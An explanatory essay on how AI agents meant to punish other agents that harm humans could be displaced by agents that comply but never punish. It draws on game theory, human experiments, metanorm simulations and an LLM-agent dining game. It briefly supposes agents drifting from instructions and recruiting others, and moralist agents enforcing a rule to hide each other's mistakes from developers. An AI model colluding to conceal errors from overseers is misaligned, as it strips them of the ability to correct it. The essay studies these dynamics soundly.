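# The second-order free-rider problem for AI agents that enforce norms protecting humans

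## Norms, sanctions and who pays for them

In the theory of cooperation, the second-order free-rider problem arises when members of a group follow a rule but leave others to punish those who break it. Punishment deters rule-breaking, but it leaves the punisher worse off. Members who don't punish benefit from the same deterrence without that loss. If the members who do better also become more numerous, the punishers dwindle until no one is left to deter rule-breaking. Economists, biologists and political scientists have mostly studied the problem to explain how people cooperate.

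The same difficulty could arise among AI agents, meaning large language models that act through tools or make moves in a game rather than only converse. Developers can try to make each agent safe on its own. They could also rely on agents to punish other agents that harm humans for profit. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies this second approach. It starts from the worry that an agent may drift away from its original instructions and recruit others, and examines whether the population as a whole can still treat humans well once no human is in control.

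### Norms and sanctions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes social norms as the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people conform to a norm on condition that they expect others to conform and believe that others think they should. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a common habit but not a norm in this sense, because nobody's brushing depends on what the neighbours do.

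A human-protecting norm is a rule among AI agents that forbids harming humans, even when the harm would profit the agent. People would design this norm and put it into the agents through training or standing instructions, whereas social norms typically grow out of people's dealings with each other without anyone designing them. Whether the agents' norm holds would still depend on how they behave.

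A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on an agent for breaking a norm. Among people it may be a fine, a snub or a prison term. Among AI agents it could be a refusal to trade or a cut in access to shared computers. Not every norm needs sanctions. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb their society's norms from infancy until conforming becomes a motive of its own, and where that process succeeds, outside penalties are unnecessary. Training an AI agent never to harm humans is meant to work in much the same way. Parsons's theory does rather poorly as a general account of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people's conduct didn't match their stated beliefs, and norms that changed faster than the theory can explain. For AI agents, sanctions would matter where training failed or its effect has worn off.

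People pay to punish even wrongs that did them no harm. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher gave one student 100 points and let that student pass up to half of them to another who had none. An onlooker with 50 points could then pay to punish the first student, who lost three points for each point the onlooker spent. The players were anonymous and met only once, so a selfish onlooker would have spent nothing. Yet roughly 60% of onlookers punished when the transfer fell short of half. Students who passed on nothing lost 42 points on average, which cost the onlooker 14. They still ended up slightly better off, with 58 points instead of the 50 they would have had after an equal split.

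Third-party punishment is punishment by someone whom the violation did not harm. The experiment is good evidence that people engage in it, although it had only 22 onlookers. It provides little evidence about whether the habit would last, because each student played once and onlookers who kept their 50 points had no chance to replace those who spent them.

### Why enforcement invites free riding

A free rider benefits from what a group produces together but leaves the producing to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that create the temptation: what each member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member is likely to lose more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice has little effect on how much the others contribute. David Hume saw that the problem is worse in larger groups. Two neighbours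 can agree to drain a meadow they share because each can see that the project fails if he backs out, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest.

A contribution can be resources, as when someone volunteers for military service, or restraint, as when someone pollutes less. A norm against harm calls for restraint, and penalties are the classic way to secure it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign strong enough to punish makes peaceful conduct the prudent choice for everybody. But somebody has to use resources to supply the penalties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this solution as exchanging one free-rider problem for another, more tolerable one, because the group now devotes extra resources to surveillance and punishment.

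Deterrence is also what economists call a public good, because nobody can practicably be excluded from it and one person's safety doesn't use up another's. If a few villagers punish thieves, thieves who expect punishment will leave the whole village alone, including the households that never punished anyone. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva, Traulsen and colleagues, 2010) applies the term "public good" to the sanctioning system itself. People who contribute to the common effort but not to the sanctions are then second-order free riders, and the paper argues that among self-interested agents their behavior should spread and eventually bring cooperation down.

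Enforcers are at the greatest disadvantage when violations are frequent, because they have to punish more often. Sigmund and colleagues report that in many early experiments punishment made people more cooperative but left them with less income overall than they would have had without it. Those experiments often stopped after six or ten rounds. Over a long enough run, cooperation becomes common, and as long as nobody punishes the cooperators, people who are willing to punish violations lose almost nothing because they rarely have to do it.

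Agents subject to a human-protecting norm fall into three types. A violator breaks the norm when it benefits from doing so. An enforcer keeps the norm and accepts a loss to punish violators. A complier keeps the norm but never accepts a loss to punish anyone, which makes it the second-order free rider. Second-order free riding includes relying on enforcement as well as benefiting from it, which matters here because the norm protects humans and not the agents themselves. A person who dealt only with compliers would come to no harm, and an inspection of a complier's own conduct would find no violation, but compliers do not help stop violations by others.

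### Selection without biology

A developer who builds a population of enforcers may not be able to keep it, because of selection, the process by which types that do better than others become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) stresses that this "evolution" need not be biological and may simply be a change in beliefs and norms over time. In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, players tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally switch at random to another way of playing.

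Agents can spread without wanting to. A company might deploy more copies of whichever AI agents earn the most, or AI agents might adopt the instructions of successful ones. In Chassang's model, agents run farms, and a farm's probability of taking over a vacant one is proportional to what it invests in expansion.

A simple rule for selection, and a standard one, is

new share = old share × (payoff of the type ÷ average payoff in the population).

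A type that makes up 10% of the population and earns 12 when the average is 10 will make up 12% in the next round. A type that earns less than average shrinks by the same rule, however well it does in absolute terms. Payoffs include a base amount that every agent receives, so a loss in one encounter lowers an agent's total without making it negative.

Invasion is the spread of an initially rare type because it does at least as well as the common type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the case where the two types do equally well at first, using a game with two strategies, A and B. When two A-players meet, each earns 2; in every other pairing, each player earns 1. In a population where everybody else plays B, a lone A-player earns 1, the same as everyone else, so selection does not remove it. While payoffs are equal, the numbers of each type can change by chance alone, which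 is called drift. If drift produces another A-player, the two can meet and earn 2 each, and A then spreads until B is gone.

A common type is evolutionarily stable when no rare type can invade it. The biologist John Maynard Smith gave the exact condition. Write π(a | b) for the payoff to a player of a who meets a player of b. Strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m, either

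π(s | s) > π(m | s),

or

π(s | s) = π(m | s) and π(s | m) > π(m | m).

For an established type to resist invasion, any newcomer must either earn less against the established type than that type earns against itself, or earn the same there but less than the established type does against newcomers. B fails this test because the newcomer A earns as much against B as B does, and earns 2 against A, where B earns 1.

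Equivalently, an evolutionarily stable type has an invasion barrier, a share of the population below which any single kind of newcomer earns strictly less than the established type. The barrier may be small, and a large enough bloc of newcomers may still take over.

AI agents raise two questions: whether they would sustain sanctions against agents that harm humans, and what would stop compliers, which follow the norm but do not punish violations, from replacing enforcers. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the other. A developer could train every agent to punish, so that sanctions exist from the first day. Whether the agents still punish after many rounds of copying depends on how well enforcers do compared with compliers, whatever the developer intended.

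### A group of ten agents

In a hypothetical group of ten agents, any agent can gain 3 by harming humans. Each enforcer gives up 1 per violator to fine that violator 1. For any one agent, let x be the number of violators and y the number of enforcers among the other nine. A violator then earns 3 − y, a complier earns 0, and an enforcer earns −x. These numbers are illustrative.

This is peer punishment, in which individual agents sanction a violation at their own cost. It takes the same form in the model of Sigmund and colleagues, where each punisher pays a fixed amount per free rider and a free rider's total fine grows with the number of punishers. Their simulations also set the punisher's cost equal to the fine, at 0.7 each.

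Suppose the group has two violators, four enforcers and four compliers. Each violator gains 3 by harming humans but is fined 1 by each enforcer, so it ends at −1. Each enforcer loses 1 for every violator it fines and ends at −2. The compliers punish no one and end at 0, the best result in the group. Four enforcers are the minimum needed to make harming humans a net loss, since a violator would break even against three and end at 1 against two. An enforcer that stopped punishing would rise from −2 to 0, and selection acts on this gap when the game repeats.

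The example's assumptions favour enforcers in some ways and disadvantage them in others. Enforcers never miss a violation or fine the wrong agent, and violators do not retaliate. But agents that comply without punishing violators face no penalty, and enforcers get no reward for punishing. Most remedies in the theory of costly punishment change one of these last two conditions or reduce the burden of imposing the fine.

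These payoffs don't include the harm from violations, because it falls on humans. In the ordinary version of the problem, which most of the theory describes, the harm falls on members of the group. For example, if each violation lowers the payoff of each of the other nine agents by 0.6, the total loss of 5.4 exceeds the violator's gain of 3. Every agent, including the violators, then loses from the others' violations.

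| Type of agent | Payoff if the harm falls on humans | Payoff if the harm falls on the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Violator | 3 − y | 3 − y − 0.6x |
| Complier | 0 | −0.6x |
| Enforcer | −x | −x − 0.6x |

With two violators, four enforcers and four compliers, the payoffs in the ordinary version are −1.6 for each violator, −1.2 for each complier and −3.2 for each enforcer. In the human-protecting version, the two violations do the same total damage, 10.8, but all of it falls on humans and none of it reduces any agent's payoff.

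## How agents that never punish displace those that do

In the group of ten agents, a complier earns 0 whatever the others do. An enforcer earns 0 when there are no violators and less when there are violators to fine. Compliers can therefore replace enforcers by earning more when there are violators, or by chance when there are none.

### While violators are present

Suppose the group has eight enforcers, one complier and one violator. The violator gains 3 by harming humans, loses 1 to each enforcer's fine, and ends at −5. Each enforcer gives up 1 to fine the violator and ends at −1. The complier stays at 0. The norm looks secure because the violator lost so much, but the complier has the highest payoff in the group because it left the fining to others.

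If we add a base amount of 10 to each agent's payoff, enforcers earn 9, the complier 10 and the violator 5, for an average of 8.7. Under the selection rule, the next round has 82.8% enforcers, 11.5% compliers and 5.7% violators. Enforcers become more common because the violator's low payoff pulls the average below what enforcers earn. But compliers grow faster, so the number of enforcers per complier falls from 8 to 7.2.

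If violators keep turning up, that ratio keeps falling, and the group may eventually have two enforcers, seven compliers and one violator. The enforcers again earn −1 and the compliers 0, but the violator now pays only two fines and keeps 1, more than any other agent. With the same base amount, the violators' share rises from 10% to 11.1% in the next round, and the enforcers' share falls from 20% to 18.2%.

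Write g for the gain from a violation, f for the fine that each enforcer imposes and E for the number of enforcers. A violator ends at g − E × f and a complier at 0, so violating pays less than complying only while

E × f > g.

In the example, doubling the fine would lower the minimum number of enforcers from four to two. This minimum doesn't depend on what enforcers lose by fining. If fining one violator lowers an enforcer's payoff by k and there are V violators, compliers are ahead of enforcers by k × V, whether or not the fines deter anyone. If k stays the same, a heavier fine narrows that gap only by reducing the number of violators.

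### While nobody violates

Without violators, enforcers and compliers earn exactly the same, so their numbers change only by drift.

If a randomly chosen agent occasionally copies another, a group that starts with eight enforcers and two compliers is equally likely to gain or lose one enforcer at each change. The probability that it reaches three enforcers before it reaches ten is (10 − 8) ÷ (10 − 3), or about 29%. With three enforcers, the fines no longer exceed the gain. Reaching ten doesn't protect the group permanently, because an agent that switches at random can become a new complier and restart the process. Given enough time, the group will lose its deterrent. Drift is much slower in large populations, so a group of thousands could keep its enforcers for much longer than a group of ten.

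Losing enforcers does not harm humans until a violator appears. A developer who counted violations before then would find none, whether the group had eight enforcers or three. The developer could detect the difference only by introducing a violator as a test.

In the example, violators harm humans even when they lose more than they gain by it. Agents that weighed losses against gains would stop, and would then be hard to distinguish from compliers. Vilela Mendes (2025), in *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises*, studies this case with a simplified version of a model by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis. Enforcers always work for the group, while self-interested agents choose how much to shirk based on the share of enforcers around them. Once that share is high enough, they stop shirking and earn the same as enforcers. Any mix above that level can persist, but Vilela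 Mendes calls it only marginally stable, meaning that nothing restores the mix if chance changes it a little. The self-interested agents never disappear, and they would start shirking again if enforcers became too few. Below a second, lower threshold, enforcers die out quickly because so few of them must share the burden of punishing many shirkers.

Vilela Mendes also places the agents in a network, where an enforcer punishes a shirking neighbour only if another enforcer is linked to both of them. The more random the links, the less often two enforcers linked to the same shirker are also linked to each other, and the harder it is for enforcement to survive.

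### The replicator equation

The replicator equation is the continuous-time form of the selection rule. For a type i with share sᵢ and payoff πᵢ, in a population whose average payoff is π̄,

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ (πᵢ − π̄).

Take a very large population in which chance puts agents together in groups of ten. Let e, c and v be the shares of enforcers, compliers and violators. An agent's nine partners include 9e enforcers and 9v violators on average, so a violator earns 3 − 9e, a complier 0 and an enforcer −9v. The average payoff is v(3 − 18e). Putting these into the equation gives

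de/dt = e v (18e − 12)

dc/dt = c v (18e − 3)

dv/dt = v [3 − 9e − v(3 − 18e)].

The signs depend mostly on how many enforcers there are. With a small number of violators present, the shares move as follows.

| Share of enforcers | Violators | Compliers | Enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | rise | fall | fall |
| 1/6 to 1/3 | rise | rise | fall |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | fall | rise | fall |
| Above 2/3 | fall | rise | rise |

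The boundary at 1/3 is where the expected fines equal the gain. It rises when violators are more common, to about 44% when they make up a fifth of the population. Between 1/3 and 2/3, fines still deter, but both violators and enforcers decline. Above 2/3, enforcers' share of the population grows, but compliers' share grows faster. The ratio of compliers to enforcers grows at a rate of 9v in every row of the table.

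When v is zero, all three equations give zero, and any mix of enforcers and compliers stays as it is. A population of enforcers is therefore not evolutionarily stable, because compliers earn the same as enforcers against either type. The equations show that nothing protects the enforcers from drift, but they leave out chance, so they don't show how fast drift would remove them.

### Experiments with people

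People often punish in situations where these payoffs imply that nobody would. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. For every token a student put into a shared project, each of the four members received 0.4 tokens, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group received 1.6. Each student ended with 20 tokens if all four kept everything and 32 if all four contributed everything. A student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything would end with 44 and leave them with 24 each.

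The students played ten rounds in which they could punish and ten in which they couldn't, some in one order and some in the other. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten points. Each point cut the target's income from that round by 10%. The punisher paid 1 token to assign one point and 30 to assign ten. Some groups stayed together throughout. The experimenters reshuffled the other groups every round, so a student in them who punished a free rider had almost no chance of benefiting if the free rider later contributed more. If the students had all cared only about money, and had known this about each other, they would never have punished and would have contributed nothing.

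| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups contributed everything they had. In the last round without it, 53% of the same students contributed nothing. Students in these groups who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the other members' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took about two thirds of their income for the round. In a second experiment, in 2002, Fehr and Gächter again found that people cooperated when they could punish free riders and stopped cooperating when they couldn't.

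This game has the second-order problem, even if it didn't stop people from punishing. The student who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 44 tokens, and the others earn 24 each. If all three assign the free rider two points, the free rider drops to 17.6 tokens and each punisher drops to 22. If one of the three declines to punish, the free rider still drops to 26.4, less than the 32 tokens that contributing would have brought. So the deterrent still works, and the student who declined has 24 tokens instead of 22.

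As in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, students who declined to punish had no chance to replace those who did. The students also never learned who had punished whom, so they couldn't copy contributors who saved their tokens by not punishing, or punish them for it. Fehr and Gächter report earnings for free riders and for whole groups, but not separately for contributors who punished and those who didn't. Their experiment is strong evidence that many people start out willing to enforce, and that the threat of punishment changes how others behave.

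Anger may explain part of this willingness. In a working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report that free riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators, and that these grew stronger the further the free riders fell short of the group's standard. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* includes a treatment in which players didn't see the results of the punishment stage, so a fine couldn't teach a free rider to behave better. Its findings count against the idea that people punish to benefit the free rider's future partners. Someone who punishes out of anger doesn't need to gain money by it, which makes the threat credible, but still ends up poorer than someone who doesn't punish. Developers of AI agents couldn't count on anger and would have to train or instruct enforcers to accept the loss.

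### Whether punishment pays over longer play

Punishment lowered earnings at the start of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, because students were still contributing little and punishing a lot. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onward, and about 20% more in the last round. Reshuffled groups earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds, and about 10% more in the final one.

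Ten rounds may be too few. Engelmann and Nikiforakis describe an experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) in which people played in fixed groups for 50 rounds, and the opportunity to punish raised both cooperation and group earnings. Engelmann and Nikiforakis caution that the players' punishment options were an important feature of that experiment.

Early losses may not always be recovered later. In these experiments, players get a new endowment each round, however much they lost in the round before, but Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that real losses can carry over. If hunters punish a companion who held back in a fight, both the companion and the punishers have less energy for the next day's hunt, so they bring back less food, which weakens them further. Since most punishment happens early, such lasting damage could cancel the gains from longer play. AI agents that paid for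 fines with money they would otherwise invest in growth could face the same problem.

Any long-run gains from punishment go to the whole group, including compliers who don't punish. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, 89% of the sanctions on students who had contributed less than everything led them to contribute more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens. That increase pays every member 1.84 tokens, so a student who had spent 2 tokens on punishment would recover them in two rounds if the increase lasted. This helps explain why punishing can make sense in a small group that stays together, but the other members get the same 1.84 tokens without spending anything. Longer play can therefore make enforcers better off than they would be in a group without enforcement, but still leave them worse off than the compliers in their own group.

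### Returns that grow with cooperation

Two recent models change the shared project instead of the punishment. In the standard game, every contributed token earns the same return however many people contribute. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) let the return rise with the share of contributors, as happens with economies of scale. They measure that share either across the whole population ("global" feedback) or within one group ("local" feedback).

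For example, suppose that in groups of five, each contribution is 1, contributions are multiplied by 3.5 and shared equally, and each enforcer fines a violator 0.1. When everybody contributes, each member earns 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. A lone violator earns 3.5 × 4 ÷ 5 = 2.8 before fines, a gain of 0.3. If a share z of the population are enforcers, the violator can expect fines of 0.4z from the other four members, so at least 75% of the population must be enforcers to deter it.

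The factor can also grow by up to 0.5 as the share of contributors rises from none to all. With global feedback, the factor is 4 when everybody contributes, the gain from violating falls to 0.2, and the population needs only 50% enforcers. With local feedback, the violator also lowers the factor in its own group from 4 to 3.9, so its gain is 0.12 and 30% enforcers are enough. If the factor starts at 4.3 instead of 3.5, local feedback makes violating unprofitable in an otherwise cooperative group even without enforcers.

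Enforcement can thus survive the loss of more enforcers than before. But compliers and enforcers in the same group receive the same return, so the feedback doesn't change the difference between their payoffs. In Wang and colleagues' equations, the enforcers' disadvantage depends on the cost of punishing and the number of violators, not on the strength of the feedback. Compliers still gain on enforcers while violators are present, and every mix of compliers and enforcers is still an equilibrium once violators are gone. A population of only violators also remains stable. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe the second-order problem as "partially mitigated" under certain conditions. Their closing discussion makes a stronger claim, but the equations support the one in the abstract.

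The result looks more favourable to enforcers in a follow-up model. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a finite population in which the return depends on how many compliers and enforcers are in the group. An all-enforcer group can then be more productive than an all-complier group, and a large enough difference makes enforcers more common even when punishing greatly reduces their own payoff. When the return depends only on the total number of contributors, enforcers are still more common than compliers in the long run, at any level of return. In that case enforcers and compliers replace each other only by chance, but violators find it harder to take over a population of enforcers than a population of compliers.

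This advantage depends on the fine being larger than what the enforcer loses by imposing it. In the ten-agent example both are 1, so the 2026 model's formula would give an advantage of zero. The model also assumes that payoffs only weakly influence which agents copy which, and that new types appear so rarely that one type always takes over before another arrives, so at most two types are ever present together. A complier is therefore never in a group where enforcers are punishing a violator, which is the situation in which compliers earn more than enforcers. The group with eight enforcers, one complier and one violator could not occur in this model.

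## Punishing those who fail to punish

Compliers have an advantage over enforcers because nobody penalises them for failing to punish violators. A metanorm, a norm that requires punishing those who fail to punish violators, would remove that advantage.

In the earlier group of eight enforcers, one complier and one violator, each enforcer still gives up 1 to fine the violator 1, but now also gives up 0.5 to fine the complier 0.5. The violator ends at −5, as before. The complier, which used to end at 0, now pays eight fines and ends at −4. Each enforcer ends at −1.5. With the same base amount of 10 and the same selection rule, the next round has 86.1% enforcers, 7.6% compliers and 6.3% violators. The number of enforcers per complier rises from 8 to 11.3, whereas without the metanorm it fell to 7.2.

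This only works while enforcers are common. Write h for the fine that each enforcer imposes on a complier, j for what the enforcer loses by imposing it, and C for the number of compliers. If each complier pays one such fine per enforcer, a complier ends at −E × h and an enforcer at −(k × V + j × C). Enforcers therefore do better than compliers when

E × h > k × V + j × C.

With one violator in the group, enforcers do better than compliers when there are six enforcers and three compliers (−2.5 each against −3), but worse when there are five and four (−3 against −2.5). A lone enforcer among eight compliers would lose 5, while each complier would lose only 0.5. Selection is therefore unlikely to make enforcers common if they start out rare. A developer could avoid this problem by starting with only enforcers.

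But the new fines also create a new way to free-ride. Suppose one of the eight enforcers keeps fining the violator but stops fining the complier. If nobody fines it for that, it ends at −1, while the seven strict enforcers end at −1.5. Such lenient enforcers can then replace strict ones, just as compliers replaced enforcers before. Once only one strict enforcer is left, the complier loses 0.5 and again does better than every enforcer.

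### Axelrod's two games

The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced metanorms in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He simulated 20 agents, each with two inherited traits. Boldness is an agent's willingness to violate the norm, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. Each trait takes one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, assigned at random at the start.

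In his norms game, every agent gets one chance per round to violate the norm. For each chance, the simulation draws a new probability S, between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the violation. The agent violates the norm if its boldness exceeds S. A violation earns the violator 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other 19 agents. An agent that sees the violation and punishes it loses 2 points, and the violator loses 9. A generation lasts four rounds. Agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies, agents that score at least one below leave none, and the rest leave one. Copying introduces small random changes.

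Axelrod ran this game five times, for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that over time the population would mostly be very bold and hardly vengeful, and the norm would collapse.

In Axelrod's metanorms game, agents can also punish those who see a violation and let it pass. Each of the 18 agents not involved has probability S, as before, of noticing this failure to punish. If one of them punishes it, the punisher's payoff falls by 2 and the target's by 9. The norm took hold in all five runs, and Axelrod argued that metanorms can prevent violations if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

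Almost twenty years later, Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran each game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which computers couldn't have managed in 1986. They found that Axelrod's conclusion about the norms game held up but his conclusion about metanorms didn't. With metanorms, the norm was in place in almost every run after 100 generations, as he had found, but it later collapsed in most of them. Initial conditions made no difference in the long run, because random changes can eventually take the population from any state to any other.

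The reason lies in how rare violations become when enforcement works. Suppose all agents are fully vengeful and have boldness b. An agent that becomes slightly bolder will add violations that each other agent sees with probability b. Such a violation earns it 3 and brings expected fines of 19 × 9 × b, or 171b. Each of the other agents loses 1 from the harm and an expected 2b from punishing. Selection depends on the difference:

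(3 − 171b) − (−1 − 2b) = 4 − 169b.

Boldness stops rising at 4/169, or about 2.4%, when this reaches zero. Galan and Izquierdo give the same value for the state in which the norm holds, using a version of the game where traits vary continuously.

At that level, the only violations left are ones that hardly anyone can see. An agent that sees one and lets it pass is just as unlikely to be caught. If S is 1%, for example, punishing the violation lowers an agent's payoff by 2, while letting it pass lowers the payoff by an expected 18 × 9 × 0.01 = 1.62. Forgiving agents therefore become more common, which leaves fewer agents to punish violations, and eventually boldness becomes the better strategy.

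Violators in Axelrod's game also benefit from lowering their competitors' scores. If the harm fell on humans instead, that 1-point benefit would disappear and boldness would settle at 3/169, about 1.8%. Agents would violate slightly less often, but their violations would be even harder to see, so letting them pass would be safer.

Galan and Izquierdo also varied the metanorms game.

| Change to the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
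|---|---|
| None | Usually collapsed in the long run |
| Random changes in traits ten times rarer | Collapsed much sooner and seldom recovered |
| Fines for non-punishers, and the cost of imposing them, cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
| Gain from a violation raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost all runs |
| Copying the better of two randomly chosen agents | Collapsed almost certainly in the long run |

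The smaller fines are probably more realistic. Galan and Izquierdo quote Yamagishi and Takahashi's remark that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting, but seldom at the colleagues who didn't complain about it. With Axelrod's numbers, an agent can gain at most 3 per round by violating the norm and can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish violations, but even penalties that large didn't sustain the norm.

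A bigger temptation to violate the norm helped sustain enforcement, which seems odd. When the reward for violating is 10, boldness settles at 11/169, about 6.5%, and agents commit violations that others are more likely to see. Agents who leave these violations unpunished are then caught more often, which keeps vengefulness high. This is an awkward result for a norm that protects humans, because each violation that helps keep vengefulness high would harm somebody.

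Axelrod's result also depends on an assumption that favours the metanorm. In his game a single trait, vengefulness, determines both how often an agent punishes violators and how often it punishes non-punishers, so no agent can do the first often and the second rarely. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last under any payoffs if the two tendencies could vary separately, because compliers would then have the advantage.

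### Moralists

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson tackled leniency directly in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). Their model includes four strategies, which Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, describe as follows:

- An easy-going cooperator is a complier.
- A cooperator-punisher is a lenient enforcer, which punishes only violators.
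- A reluctant cooperator violates until someone punishes it, and cooperates from then on without punishing others.
- A moralist cooperates and punishes violators, non-punishers and those who fail to punish non-punishers.

Suppose the group of ten has seven moralists, one lenient enforcer, one complier and one violator. Each moralist fines the lenient enforcer and the complier 0.5 each for leniency, losing 0.5 per fine. The lenient enforcer loses 1 for fining the violator and 3.5 from the moralists' fines, so it ends at −4.5. Each moralist loses 1 for fining the violator and 1 for the two leniency fines, so it ends at −2. The complier ends at −3.5 and the violator at −5, so moralists now do best.

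Moralists do better than agents that shirk if the fines on a shirker total more than it saves by shirking. That requires heavy enough fines or enough moralists to impose them. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues likewise conclude from the 1992 model that cooperation lasts only if there are enough moralists.

The same comparison explains the "anything else" in the title, because it doesn't include the norm's benefits. Suppose a rule requires every agent to throw away 2 each round, and a group has nine moralists and one agent that refuses. The refuser saves 2 but loses 9 in fines. Each moralist throws away 2 and spends 1 on fining the refuser, ending at −3. An agent that threw away its 2 but declined to fine the refuser would end at −6, because the other eight moralists would each fine it 0.5. So no agent gains by dropping the rule alone, although all ten would be better off without it.

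For a norm that protects humans, the most useful property of metanorms is that moralists can sustain a norm even if the agents don't benefit from it. The fines therefore work the same way when the beneficiaries are outside the population. But moralists could just as well sustain a rule that agents must hide each other's mistakes from their developers, depending on which rule they start with.

### The regress

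Adding punishers of a higher order only moves the free-rider problem up one level, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out. Boyd and Richerson's moralists move it up two levels. If one of the seven moralists in the last example stopped fining the lenient enforcer, that moralist would end at −1.5 and the other six at −2. Another agent would then have to fine that moralist, and any agent that failed to do so would have to be fined as well.

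One possible solution is a self-referring rule, under which failing to punish any breach is itself a breach. Chassang's model of AI agents that share with humans uses recursive enforcement of this general kind. Alternatively, an institution could fine members for not supporting enforcement. But individual agents applying a self-referring rule have to know who punished whom at every level, which takes much more information than knowing who violated the norm.

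It also helps that each further level usually costs less than the one below it. An enforcer only has to fine a complier when there is a violation and somebody fails to punish it. It only has to fine a lenient enforcer when, on top of that, somebody lets the complier off. Suppose there is one violation every ten rounds, one violation in ten goes unpunished by somebody, and one in ten of those lapses is in turn excused by somebody else. With the fines used so far, an enforcer then loses on average

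- 0.1 per round on violators,
- 0.005 per round on compliers, and
- 0.0005 per round on lenient enforcers.

An agent that skipped only the last duty would gain 1/200 as much as one that stopped fining violators. A weak tendency to copy the majority might outweigh so small a gain. The fines can still deter at full strength, since a fine is no burden to enforcers unless they have to impose it. But if lapses are common at every level, the burden of enforcement doesn't shrink in this way.

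None of this helps when there are no violations. Compliers can be identified only when they fail to punish a violator, so without violators the moralists have nobody to fine at any level, and moralists, lenient enforcers and compliers all earn 0. The number of moralists then drifts by chance, as it did without the metanorm. If the group has eight moralists and two compliers, the probability that it falls to five moralists before it reaches ten is (10 − 8) ÷ (10 − 5), or 40%. If a violator returned when only five moralists were left, compliers would earn more than moralists, and selection would speed up the decline that chance had started.

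In Galan and Izquierdo's simulations, agents near the state where the norm holds often had exactly the same payoff, so vengefulness drifted randomly until it was too low to recover when violations resumed. This drift also explains why the norm collapsed sooner when random changes were rarer. Each change might produce a bold agent, whose violations would restore vengeful agents' advantage, so fewer changes left more time for drift.

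A developer might get the same benefit by staging violations in which no human is harmed. Agents that failed to react would reveal themselves as compliers, and the others could fine them before they became too numerous. This would work only if the agents believed the violations were real and the developer staged them often enough to outpace drift.

### Moralists at dinner

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tested Boyd and Richerson's strategies on language-model agents running Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Eight agents met in two groups of four to eat in a simulated pub or café and split the bill. In this game, called the Diner's Dilemma, each agent prefers the premium meal, but ordering it shifts part of the cost onto the others, so it counts as a violation. The agents then decided whether to punish those who had ordered it, and moralists could also punish agents that hadn't punished.

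The experimenters assigned the strategies in the agents' prompts. After each meal, a formula decided whether an agent would switch to the strategy of another agent picked at random. If π is the agent's own payoff and π′ the other's, the probability of switching was

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(π′ − π)).

It is 50% when the two have earned the same, and about 73% when the other is ahead by 1. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each. They used two starting mixes, and either fixed the fine and its cost or left both to the model.

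| Fine, and cost to the punisher | Start: 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 2 reluctant | Start: 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 3 reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators take over |
| 3 and 1 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 6 and 1 | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

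The agents always ordered the meal their strategy called for and punished reliably. The model could evidently act as a moralist when told to, but the experiment provides no evidence on whether it would choose to, since the prompts set the strategies and the formula selected among them. The model's own inclinations had more room to affect the outcome when it set the fines itself. The enforcers lost both times it did so, possibly because the fines were too low to offset the gain from a premium meal. A developer who wanted moralists to last would probably have to set the fines as well as the strategies.

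Each combination of settings was run only once, so chance could easily explain why the heavier fine gave moralists a complete victory in one mix but not in the other. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call the results preliminary. The conditions were also fairly easy for enforcers. The harm fell on fellow diners instead of outsiders, and no agent kept violating after being punished, because reluctant cooperators reform at the first punishment.

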